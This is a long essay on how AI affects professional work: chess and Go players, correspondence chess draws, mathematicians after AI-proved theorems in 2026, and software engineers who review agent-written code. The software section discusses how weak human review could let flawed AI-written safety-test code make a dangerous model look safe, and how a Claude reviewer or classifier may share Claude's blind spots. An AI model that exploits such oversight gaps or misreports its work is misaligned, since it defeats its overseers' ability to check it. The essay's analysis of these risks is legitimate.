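Professional chess survived Deep Blue's victory in 1997. Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million moves by elite players between 1985 and 2021 and found that decisions improved fairly steadily. Young players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when computers and the internet gave them access to games and analysis that had previously required books or a coach. The youngest grandmaster in 1958 was 15, and the record is now 12 years and four months. Newer neural-network engines, which transformed Go, had no significant effect on the best chess players, perhaps because these players had already trained with very strong machines for two decades.

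The game has also kept its audience. Chess.com, the largest chess website, passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022, helped by the pandemic and a television drama about a chess prodigy. In November 2026, Gukesh D began defending the world title against Javokhir Sindarov (Lichess' *2026 World Chess Championship Preview* (2026)), in a match sponsored by the software company Salesforce. The championship's prize money has not grown with the game's popularity. The prize fund for the title match was $3 million in 1990 and $2.5 million in 2024, which is far less after inflation. Prize funds depend heavily on individual sponsors, so AI is not an obvious cause of the decline.

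Top players' success is also weak evidence about ordinary professionals, most of whom win much less. In Go, Shin Jin-seo's winnings were about 1.42 billion won (roughly $1 million) in the first eleven months of 2022, according to Asia Business Daily's *Did the Chinese Player Who Defeated Shin Jinseo Use 'AI Tricks'?*.

To keep the contest human, major tournaments search players for electronic devices, and organisers may delay the broadcast of moves so that nobody outside can send help. Online play is harder to control, and Shin, Kim and Kim note that reports of cheating in chess and Go increased when the pandemic moved matches online.

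They also showed that their measure of learning, the gap in quality between a player's moves and the machine's, could detect a real case of cheating in professional Go. By the same measure, an honest player who learns enough from AI starts to look like a cheat. In 2022 a Chinese professional accused another, who had beaten Shin Jin-seo, of using AI. The accused player had impressed observers by playing like an AI, which is what professionals now train to do. Players therefore depend on their opponents' trust as well as their results, and an accusation can damage their reputation even if nobody proves it.

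### Correspondence chess, where engines are allowed

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them use any engine they like. The player can still overrule the engine at every move, but almost every game is now a draw.

| Event | Games finished | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| 32nd world championship final, 2020–2022 | 136 | 119 (87.5%) |
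| The same final without one player who lost 13 games | 120 | 116 (96.7%) |
| 33rd final, by late November 2023 | 55 | 55 (100%) |

The figures for the 32nd final come from the forum post *32nd iccf wc statistics*, and those for the 33rd from a discussion among players and programmers, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*. The first 55 games may overstate the eventual draw rate, because players often agree draws early while a losing player may play on for months. But *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) puts the rate at around 98% in many tournaments.

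Jon Edwards won the 32nd title on a tie-break, with two wins and 14 draws. One win came from an opponent's clerical error, as Edwards (2023) admits in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. The essay also describes what a human could still contribute. In 2017 Edwards beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move he had found before the game. Engines had missed it because it seemed at first to lose a piece.

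Such opportunities became much rarer once engines adopted neural networks. In the 32nd final, Edwards spent 38 moves manoeuvring to make Sergey Osipov advance a pawn one square, a plan he thought "no computer would consider or find" (*32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*). The next step would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50. Edwards tried another plan, and the game ended in a draw after 119 moves.

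Correspondence players also choose openings that suit them, research their opponents' past games, and decide among moves that the engine rates as almost equal. But their role is close to ceremonial in one sense, because their judgement hardly ever changes the result. The draw rate alone does not prove that the human adds nothing, since good play by both sides normally leads to a draw. A fairer test would match players using engines against the same engines running alone.

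Organisers are now looking for other ways to separate the players. Nickel describes a trial tournament of 78 games that began in November 2025. A win earns five points and an equal draw earns each player two, but if one player has more material left in a draw, that player receives three points and the opponent one. The retired physicist who devised the system donated the $2,000 prize money. The final of a correspondence World Cup in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, ended in June 2026 after almost four years. Its organisers had added a further tie-break that favoured the lower-rated player (KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026)).

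### Is chess a model for other work?

People in other occupations, including some mathematicians, now compare themselves with chess players and hope their professions will survive in the same way. The argument for this hope is that people value human performance for itself. Anyone can watch two engines play better chess, but fans prefer human games for their personalities, mistakes and comebacks, and Digital Watch reports the same of Go. Some professional services may have a similar appeal. Customers at a German savings bank were more willing to follow the same investment advice when they knew a banker had helped produce it. Some readers may also want a novel translated by a person, even if a machine's version is just as good.

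Go also offers a model for training. Choi and colleagues suggest that in work where a machine cannot take responsibility, such as sentencing criminals, people could learn from AI and then decide without it. This would preserve both the skill and the decision, but it makes sense only if people decide well enough on their own.

But most clients buy professional work for the result. A patient wants the cancer found, and a company wants its manual to be correct. Chess can ban engines because both players accept the same handicap and spectators come to see the struggle. If a hospital banned software that finds more cancers, it would miss more of its patients' cancers to preserve its radiologists' sense of purpose. Keeping a human in the post through a licensing law would not make clients value the human's effort. Also, only a limited number of people can earn a living by being watched.

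Correspondence chess is the better comparison for work that clients buy for its result. Edwards calls it a "canary in the coal mine" and predicts that accountants, doctors and lawyers will be under stress within a decade. This prediction goes further than the evidence, because chess has fixed rules, a complete view of the board and engines that hardly ever make a losing mistake. Radiologists still reject hundreds of false alarms from medical software, so their judgement changes what happens to patients. If the software became as reliable as a chess engine, a radiologist with full power to overrule it might change the result about as rarely as a correspondence player does.

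## Research mathematicians

A research mathematician's title is a university post. Other mathematicians award these posts, based largely on the theorems candidates have proved. They also decide which proofs are correct, by refereeing one another's papers, and which problems are worth working on. Mathematicians have no licence to protect them, and no rule keeps machines out of mathematics, whereas the rules of chess keep them out of tournament games. A theorem is equally true whoever proves it. In 2026 AI took over much of the proving, and software rather than referees established that the year's most famous proof was correct.

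### Why theorems decided careers

Mathematicians credit a theorem to the person who proves it first, and someone who proves it a month later usually gets very little. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann told a newspaper that priority was the main standard for hiring and promotion until the end of August 2026, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis describes an unwritten code in which definitions earn no credit, explaining other people's work counts against a mathematician, and the best jobs go to those who proved the hardest theorems. Bessis, who left mathematics to found a machine-learning company, considers his best work to be two definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. His standing rose because he proved a well-known conjecture, using one of those definitions.

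Bessis admits that the code had advantages. Colleagues can check a proof, which leaves less room for favouritism. Mathematicians could rarely solve a famous problem without inventing new concepts, so a proof was good evidence that its author had understood something new. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) adds that whoever took the last step in solving a major problem gained the standing to judge which other problems were important.

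Because of AI, a correct proof no longer shows that its author understands it. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) describe how one of them refereed a journal paper in late September and began to suspect AI had written all of it. The paper's author had disclosed some help from AI, and the referee did not doubt the results, but he could not tell from the paper how much its author had understood.

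### From May to November 2026

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, traces the change over six months. In May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved a fairly famous conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, its models solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once, covering nearly 400 groups of related problems, in what mathematicians now call "The Drop".

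On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859 as a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Terence Tao, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. DeepTech reports that the proof took Alpöge and Claude about six weeks.

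The Italian mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had spent nearly 12 years working on his own proof without AI. His unfinished 900-page draft appeared within hours of Alpöge's announcement, and mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, people may learn more from it than from the machine's proof, but Masullo would still have come second under the old rules.

### Who certified the Riemann proof?

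Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code rather than an ordinary paper. Lean is a programming language that makes each step of a proof explicit enough for a computer to check that it follows from the definitions, assumptions and earlier results. This check works even if nobody understands the argument. A person reading one line every five seconds, for 2,000 hours a year, would need almost 12 years to finish the code.

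Lean cannot check whether the definitions mean what people think they mean. If someone mistakenly defined a prime as an odd number greater than one that is divisible only by one and itself, Lean would accept a proof that every prime is odd, although 2 is a prime. So experts still had to check that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* on the day of the announcement.

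Within about a day, members of the Lean community confirmed that the statement was correct and ran the proof through several independent checkers. According to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026), two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

Software therefore checked the 17 million lines, while people checked that the lines proved the right theorem. This is better than having a radiologist check an AI's reading of a scan, because the checking programs are separate from the AI that wrote the proof and are free of the fatigue and complacency that can affect a human checker. The human part is small but still matters, because a wrong definition could make the whole proof worthless.

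Only people who know the subject can tell whether a machine has proved the right theorem. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, saw a chance of a world in which "human expertise in mathematics is totally lost", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August.

Hadari and Koberda distinguish knowledge (results and the arguments that support them) from understanding (a grasp of how the ideas fit together). Once Lean had checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians knew the hypothesis was true and could say why they accepted it, but could not yet explain why the argument worked. On 25 November there was still no complete human explanation, and the Clay Institute had not recognised the proof, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026). Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have started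 writing a readable guide.

Months earlier, Bessis had imagined something similar, a two-million-line Lean proof of the same hypothesis. He argued that a proof nobody can read adds little to mathematics, even if it is correct, because other people cannot build on its ideas. His example was the company Math Inc's 200,000-line Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres. Other mathematicians had been working on the same task for years, but Math Inc got the credit for finishing first. The mathematicians were left with code that needed a great deal of work before anyone could reuse it, and that work earns little standing.

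### What early-career mathematicians said

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, three doctoral students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* on 29 October. They had planned to survey only their own department, to support a letter about the difficulties AI was causing, but the questionnaire spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States, answered it. Almost all answered before OpenAI's October release, and all answered before the Riemann proof.

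The figures below come from Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) and Romero's *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (2026). Not every respondent answered every question.

| Subject of the question | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
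| Getting a tenure-track post | 76.3% harder | 6.9% easier |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

The first question was whether the chance of staying had changed "over the last couple of months", but not by how much, so someone whose chance had fallen from 90% to 85% counts the same as someone who had nearly given up. AI had led 81% to consider changing their plans, but only 8% had decided to.

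Many respondents use AI even though they dislike it. Of those who described their use, 85% use it to search the literature, 68% to look for mistakes and 54% to prove particular results, while 13% have had it produce complete proofs. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of users pay for a subscription themselves. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month from a student's or postdoc's income on the top ChatGPT plan, mostly because they fear falling behind.

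The fear that someone else will get credit for a result first has also made some respondents more secretive. One described a visitor who discussed an unsolved problem with a research group and agreed to work on it together without AI. A few days later, the visitor emailed the group's leader a complete proof written by AI. Other respondents now avoid describing unfinished work at conferences or listing ideas for future research in their papers. Some supervisors told students who came to them with a question to ask AI instead, and some young researchers said that professors had sent them AI-written proofs to check.

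People who were worried about AI had more reason to answer the questionnaire and pass it on, and the researchers say the sample is not representative, so the survey can't establish what share of young mathematicians will leave. Academic jobs were also scarce before AI. In *Results from a 2016 Pilot Survey on Math Post-docs* (2017), only 25% of the postdocs had moved to tenure-track posts in departments that award doctorates. Still, the answers to the AI questionnaire were so one-sided that self-selection seems unlikely to explain all of them, and the questionnaire missed the two largest shocks of the autumn.

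Established mathematicians have less to lose from AI than students do. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI "a fantastic tool" for someone at his career stage and has used it to prove new theorems. A student who does the same still has to persuade a hiring committee that the theorems are evidence of ability.

### What should mathematicians do now?

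In September, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", as Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports. He can still prove theorems, as Lee Sedol could have kept playing Go, but he no longer expects his proofs to make a difference to what people know. It would now be hard to name a problem that only people could solve, although readers cannot tell from the published successes how many attempts failed or how much human guidance the machines needed.

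Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, accept most of this but are more hopeful. They want mathematicians to give up the "ownership culture", in which people compete for priority and publications, and to value understanding, judgement and communication instead. Mathematicians would choose questions, make sense of what machines find, and repair gaps in the existing literature. They argue that even if machines also became better at choosing questions, mathematics would still be part of human culture, which only people can carry on.

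Jeremy Avigad, who works on computer-checked proof at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to treating AI for mathematics as just asking a machine for theorems. Avigad (2026) thinks colleagues fear losing the pleasure of being absorbed in a problem more than losing their jobs. The essay, *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, recalls how bitterly some mathematicians resisted the abstract methods of the early twentieth century. As late as 1964, Carl Ludwig Siegel compared the author of a modern textbook to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden. Mathematics survived, and most mathematicians now use those methods. But then, one group of mathematicians was replacing another's style, and people were still needed to prove things with the new methods, so the precedent is less reassuring about mathematicians' jobs than about mathematics.

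Bessis thinks mathematicians should admit publicly that theorems were only ever a convenient measure of understanding. He wanted them to do so before an AI company claimed to have "solved" mathematics, because afterwards they would look like sore losers. The timing makes his argument awkward, but he can point out that William Thurston, a winner of the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, said the same long before AI could prove anything difficult.

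Other mathematicians refuse to use AI, and some call themselves "AI vegans". Weinreich's essay *The crisis of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) proposes that departments reserve posts for people who avoid AI and give AI-free papers more weight in promotion. Tasmin, in *Mathematicians need to act*, argues that using a technology is always a choice and that mathematicians could organise against it, as workers in other occupations have done. The case for avoiding AI is strongest in training, because a student who always asks AI may never learn to think through a problem.

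Refusing AI consistently is difficult, however. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) asks whether an "AI-free" paper could cite results that used AI. The question became harder to avoid in November, when Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, because hundreds of papers and books explore what follows if the hypothesis is true. A mathematician who avoids AI must now either rely on Claude's proof or continue to treat the hypothesis as unproved.

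Many more mathematicians oppose AI companies than refuse to use their products. In September, more than 20 Fields medallists, including Tao, published a declaration criticising the companies for treating unsolved problems as benchmarks. Over 7,200 mathematicians signed it within days. Tao also expects AI to change how people do mathematics.

### Is understanding enough?

In the MIT survey, the most common reasons respondents gave for choosing mathematics were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty. Solving problems came third. These answers seem to support those who want understanding to replace proving. But more than half of the respondents said they would rather leave if the only work left were "proof digestion", which means explaining and organising proofs that machines have found.

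These answers are compatible if people understand mathematics mainly by struggling with it. One respondent compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and anyone can walk across, but someone who has never climbed down into the valley will not know why the bridge has to be there. Hadari and Koberda similarly treat "figuring out" as a part of mathematics distinct from understanding. Students can still figure things out for themselves when a machine has already found the answer, just as they do in exercises with known solutions, but many evidently do not want to make a career of it.

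Etingof and Gerovitch give several reasons to expect continued demand for mathematicians: universities change slowly, students like human teachers, some donations can be used only for academic mathematics, and applications are likely to grow. Some of these reasons would preserve existing posts even if the people in them no longer contributed to research. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, says AI could "hollow out the function while leaving the career structure superficially untouched". A professor in such a post would have a largely ceremonial role as a researcher, though perhaps a real one as a teacher.

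Newcomers need someone to fund new posts. One survey respondent asked why a university would hire a postdoc for $40,000 a year if it could give a professor $2,000 worth of AI computing. Others doubted that any funder would support large numbers of young researchers to tidy up machine-generated proofs. In October, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a $15 million programme for workshops, access to models and checking AI-assisted results. A commenter on Tao's blog estimated that spending all of it on salaries would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

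Companies might pay for more mathematics, but probably the kind they can use. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) predicts that market forces will eventually take over pure mathematics. Teaching seems the most likely source of funding for mathematical understanding for its own sake. But teaching is also under pressure, because AI can do students' homework. Bessis quotes a Harvard postdoc who has seen fewer students come for help.

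A profession based on understanding would also need a way to recognise understanding, and the number of papers someone writes is already a poor guide. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a news report that a publisher removed 200 papers one statistician had written in under a year. He acknowledged using AI but defended the papers' quality.

Etingof and Gerovitch would rely more on talks, discussions and oral examinations, where candidates have to answer without AI. This would probably work well for a shortlist, but a committee cannot examine several hundred applicants in person. If it could no longer judge them by their theorems, it might choose the shortlist by famous universities and supervisors. The old system was harsh, but it let unknown applicants beat well-connected ones by proving a theorem. Oral examinations would also give confident speakers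 an advantage over people who think slowly.

Understanding is harder to measure than proof, and by Meyer and Rowan's reasoning this may help mathematicians keep their posts. The same difficulty would make it hard for people outside the profession to tell whether mathematicians were still doing anything useful.

AI may also take over the explaining. Bessis thought in the spring that models had almost no ability to turn a raw formal proof into clear, reusable mathematics, but he expected machines to surpass people at this eventually. Windows on Theory warns that anyone who believes AI is inherently unable to pose problems, write explanations or build theories will be disappointed. It would be unwise to plan a career on the assumption that explanation is safe from AI, given how quickly forecasts about proofs failed in 2026. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the mathematician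 Timothy Gowers has imagined people selecting from a vast amount of AI-generated mathematics and writing books about it, though a machine could presumably write those books too.

A machine cannot understand something for a person, however well it explains it. Bessis compares mathematics to exercise and points out that people still go to the gym although robots are stronger. This gives people a good reason to keep learning mathematics, and may give some of them a purpose. But the comparison does not show that mathematicians will still be paid for their work, since most people at a gym pay to be there and only the trainers earn a living from it.

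## Software engineers

Lean confirmed a proof that no mathematician had read. Most software has no such check, because nobody writes down exactly what a program should do in every case. Companies instead rely on engineers to read new code before it goes into use. Until about 2025, those engineers also wrote most of the code. Many now describe what they want to a coding agent, an AI system that writes the code, runs it and fixes what fails. The engineers then decide whether to accept the result. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

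In September 2026 Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code, according to a stock-market filing described in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April, up from 50% the previous autumn, and said its engineers approve the code (EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026)). Figures for the wider industry are lower and rougher. Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026) reports that AI generates 47% of new code, based on a survey of developers by the software company JetBrains.

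These shares are a poor guide to how much faster engineers work because, as Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out, nobody knows how to convert one into the other. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. 金融界's machine-written item also gives a third-quarter figure of 45 times the 2024 level, but a jump that large within a few months needs better confirmation. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done, assuming the code is as good as before, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

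### How code review works

In code review, a second engineer decides whether new code can be added to the shared program. The author submits the change with a note explaining its purpose, and automated tests check that the program still behaves correctly in the cases they cover. The reviewer reads the changed lines, and other files if needed, to see what the change affects. The reviewer also considers whether the code does what the note describes, whether it could fail or let in an attacker, and whether the next engineer will be able to follow it. The reviewer then asks for corrections or approves the change, and the author merges it only after approval.

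Engineers who write their own code understand it before the review begins, but those who submit an agent's code may only have skimmed it. For two people to still understand the change, the engineer and the reviewer both have to read it properly.

Suppose each engineer on a team writes 100 lines a day, reviews 100 lines by a colleague, and can carefully read 200 lines an hour. The team then adopts agents, so each engineer must read their own agent's code as well as the colleague's. All the figures are invented except the eightfold rise, which comes from Anthropic.

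| | Before agents | Output doubles | Output rises eightfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines each engineer submits per day | 100 | 200 | 800 |
| Lines each engineer has to read per day | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Hours needed at 200 lines an hour | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| Share an engineer can read carefully in two hours | 100% | 100% | 25% |

An engineer who sets aside two hours a day to review code can keep up until output doubles. At eight times the old output, careful reading takes the whole working day. An engineer who still has only two hours must read four times as fast or leave three-quarters of the code unread, and can approve the code either way. Lines of code are a reasonable measure of a reviewer's workload, though a bad measure of productivity, because wordy code also takes time to read.

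Unlike in the example, some lines need much less attention than others. Renaming a variable in 50 files is one decision, and a throwaway script may need no review. Teams can also ask for smaller changes. One developer at Microsoft is building a tool to split up large changes, now that a colleague can generate one that touches 90 files.

Even so, Anthropic's staff cannot read everything their agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Non-technical employees, who presumably produce less code than engineers, would need half their working week to read all their agents' output. Staff increasingly build tools to monitor the agents instead.

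### The "hollow orchestrator"

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) use the term "hollow orchestrator" for a developer who keeps the role but cannot follow the work they approve. Unlike a loan consultant at Main Finance, who could not overrule the system, this developer still has a veto but doesn't know when to use it.

The term describes a risk the researchers inferred rather than counted. In their study, 448 developers at Microsoft wrote about where they wanted AI in their work over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers used AI models to sort the 1,535 answers by how much control each developer would give up. In 74% of the answers, the developer kept the decision, and AI could at most produce work that took effect after the developer approved it. In another 10%, AI would go ahead unless the developer stopped it, and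 in 16% it would act alone.

Developers were less willing to give up mandatory approval for tasks they identified with, and more willing for tasks they found demanding. The second result is worrying because review becomes more demanding as the amount of code grows. But both effects were small, and the answers show what developers wanted rather than how carefully they review, since someone who wants to approve every change can still approve most of them after a glance.

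*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, October 2026) describes how a developer might become hollow. In this scenario, AI writes more of the code and reviews more of the changes each month, while the developer writes less and approves more. The developer's judgement does not improve, there is more output than anyone can follow, and expertise fades too slowly for anyone to notice. The paper relies mainly on earlier studies for evidence, including the one of radiation-treatment staff who felt their intuition rusting. It also quotes a developer who expected to miss more errors as their knowledge went stale.

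The closest thing to a first-hand account is a quotation from an unnamed employee in Anthropic's June report. The employee describes feeling that nothing they do matters on days when everything works. When everything breaks, they say, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This describes a loss of both purpose and understanding, but one quotation cannot show how many engineers feel this way.

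### What one engineer can now build

In the October study, which was mainly about gains, 331 developers at Microsoft gave usable answers when asked whether AI let them do anything at work that they could not do before. They described doing familiar work faster in 45% of the answers, work that had been beyond their skills or not worth the effort in 36.9%, and new kinds of work, such as directing agents, in 12.4%.

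One developer had tedious website updates to make that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Automating them without AI would have taken about 30 hours, still too long to be worthwhile, so nobody would have made them. With AI, the automation took an hour. Another developer, who used to work only on the back end (the part of a system that users don't see), can now build the whole system. People who would once have needed a team or a favour from a colleague can try out an idea in an afternoon.

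Anthropic reports gains on a larger scale. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in September the company made claude.ai about three times faster in a two-week sprint, with Claude writing fixes across more than 3,000 changes. That is about 300 changes per working day. There were no reports that the company had to reverse any of them, which suggests that the tests and reviews worked well enough, but not that a person understood every change.

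Users benefit from these gains whether or not the engineer enjoyed the work. But the most striking gains come when engineers work outside their expertise, where they are least able to judge the result. A back-end engineer may not recognise a badly built screen. One security engineer at Anthropic said that Claude had proposed something "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a talented junior, and it took experience to see the problem. Missing such a problem matters little in a private tool or a prototype, but a great deal in a system that handles payments or medical records.

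### Who misses writing code?

For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (September 2026), Alami, Paja and Tiwari interviewed 21 people at a Danish software company about a year after it began to promote AI. The company has 1,200 employees and makes software for public health, taxation and government, where failures have serious consequences. The researchers identified five psychological costs and counted how many people in each role mentioned each one.

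| Cost | Engineers (10) | Architects (3) | Testers (3) | Managers (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about answering for AI's work | 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Disrupted identity as a craftsperson | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Less meaning and satisfaction | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Greater mental load | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Distress about an uncertain future | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The engineers could still reject code, but many no longer wrote it themselves. One said that "being a software engineer who writes code is sort of who I was", and that he now prompts an AI and reads what it produces. Another felt that some machine had made the final product. The engineers were still responsible for the code, so one checked the AI's output line by line. Another said the work would go much faster without that responsibility.

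The testers lost less because their job had always been to judge other people's work. One liked using AI to find gaps in her tests and said her enjoyment had not changed. Architects, who design systems and leave most of the coding to others, were among the most enthusiastic. One was delighted to have "a developer in my back pocket" for building prototypes, but he also complained that AI took away the fun parts and left him "a prompt monkey".

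Some engineers coped by redefining their job as delivering software or guarding its design. Others practised coding by hand, including one who begins each day by coding without AI. A few put up with the loss. When the researchers asked one of them how he dealt with the extra mental burden, he said he just kept going.

Ten out of ten is a dramatic result, but one relevant remark was enough for a person to be counted, and the interviewers asked directly about concerns. The participants were volunteers recruited through the director of the company's AI programme. Nearly all had at least ten years' experience, so the study offers little evidence about people who learned to program with AI. The company also assessed staff on a five-level scale of AI use, which some found threatening, so part of the distress came from management rather than from the technology. The contrast between engineers and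 testers is still plausible, and it resembles the one between experienced consultants and newcomers at Main Finance.

Anthropic (2025) found a wider range of reactions among its own staff. In August 2025 it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of Claude Code sessions. One person who had programmed for 25 years called the change the end of an era. Another had expected to feel scared or bored but was excited, having found that they enjoyed the result of writing code rather than the writing itself. Some missed being absorbed in coding but gladly gave that up to get more done.

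These employees did not answer anonymously and were describing their employer's main product, so they had a reason to sound positive, which makes their complaints more credible than their enthusiasm. The study also describes an early stage, when more than half of the staff said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. By June 2026, one employee had not written any code for about five months.

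### Do measurements support the interviews?

The October study summarises several experiments and studies of code that bear on what engineers say. Experienced developers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI tools from early 2025 but believed they had been faster. Agents have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The mistaken belief is still a good reason to distrust what engineers report about their own speed, including the 50% productivity gain that Anthropic's staff claimed in 2025. Other trials did find gains, including a set of field experiments in which developers completed 26% more tasks with AI.

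The complaint about checking has reasonable support. In a 2024 study, developers using AI suggestions spent more time verifying them than on any other activity. A 2026 study of open-source projects found that adopting Cursor, an AI coding tool, sped up development at first but also led to more complex code and more warnings from automatic checkers, which contributed to a later slowdown. This is consistent with reviewers letting through code they would once have sent back, although the developers may simply have written it less carefully.

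In a 2026 experiment, people working with an autonomous agent reported a weaker understanding of their work than people using a more limited assistant did. This agrees with the interviews, but it again relies on what participants said rather than on a test. None of these studies measured whether experienced engineers had become worse at finding bugs, so the measurements support the engineers' reports of heavier checking better than the fear of lost skill.

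### The engineers who check AI

At an AI company, code review also helps people keep control of AI. Claude writes code that Anthropic uses to develop later versions of Claude, and in September the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). A mistake in the code for a safety test could make a dangerous model look safe. If the engineer who approves that code cannot understand it, the company has lost one of its checks without changing any rule.

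The 2025 study of Anthropic's staff describes a "paradox of supervision" in which engineers need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose those skills by relying on it. One engineer said they worried much more about oversight than about their own abilities. Others occasionally practised without AI, and some thought their skills would come back if needed.

Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it can merge. In a test on past code, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is valuable, since people had let those bugs through. But the test did not measure how many bugs the tool would miss that people do catch, which is what matters if it replaces them. A Claude reviewer may also miss the same kinds of errors as the Claude that wrote the code, because it is less independent of the AI it is checking than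 the programs that checked the Riemann proof were.

Anthropic also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less and less often, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. Claude has undoubtedly improved, but people who understand less of the code would also correct Claude less. Another Claude classifies each session as a success or failure, partly by whether it needed corrections, so some sessions may count as successes because nobody noticed the mistake.

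Engineers can no longer realistically read every line with equal care at this volume. It makes more sense to save human attention for the code where a mistake would do the most harm, such as security controls and the tests used to decide whether a model is safe to release, and to limit how much of that code agents may submit in a day. This would slow a small part of the work somewhat and let engineers build everything else as fast as they can.

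People who can judge code would still be needed. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic now hires for a smaller share of junior technical positions, and that its hiring managers put more weight on judgement and less on technical expertise. Engineers have traditionally learned that judgement by writing code in junior jobs. Anthropic can recruit people who learned it elsewhere, but not for long if other employers make the same choice.

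## Insurance doctors and job-centre counsellors who sign off automated decisions

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that company doctors at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, rejected claims without opening the patient's file. In Poland, job-centre counsellors could change the category a computer gave an unemployed person, but early statistics show they did so in fewer than one case in 100.

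Cigna's system compared each claim with a list, and Poland's added up points from a questionnaire, so neither was AI in the modern sense. But in both cases the rules required a human decision and the human hardly took part, which an employer could arrange just as easily with AI. The cases also show that software's results can go through unchanged even when the software is simple or unpopular with staff.

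### Rejecting claims in batches

Many American states require an insurer to have its own doctor, or medical director, review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. Regulators expect the medical director to examine the patient's records and use medical judgement. Cigna's PXDX system (short for procedure-to-diagnosis) bypassed most of this review. The company listed the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. If a claim did not match the list, the system marked it for rejection, and a medical director signed the rejections in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor told ProPublica.

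According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 claims take 100 hours in total. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that the system let doctors reject claims without examining them. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. However, Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built PXDX, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. Cigna also pointed out that it was refusing payment rather than treatment, since patients had already received their care, but the refusals still left them with the bill.

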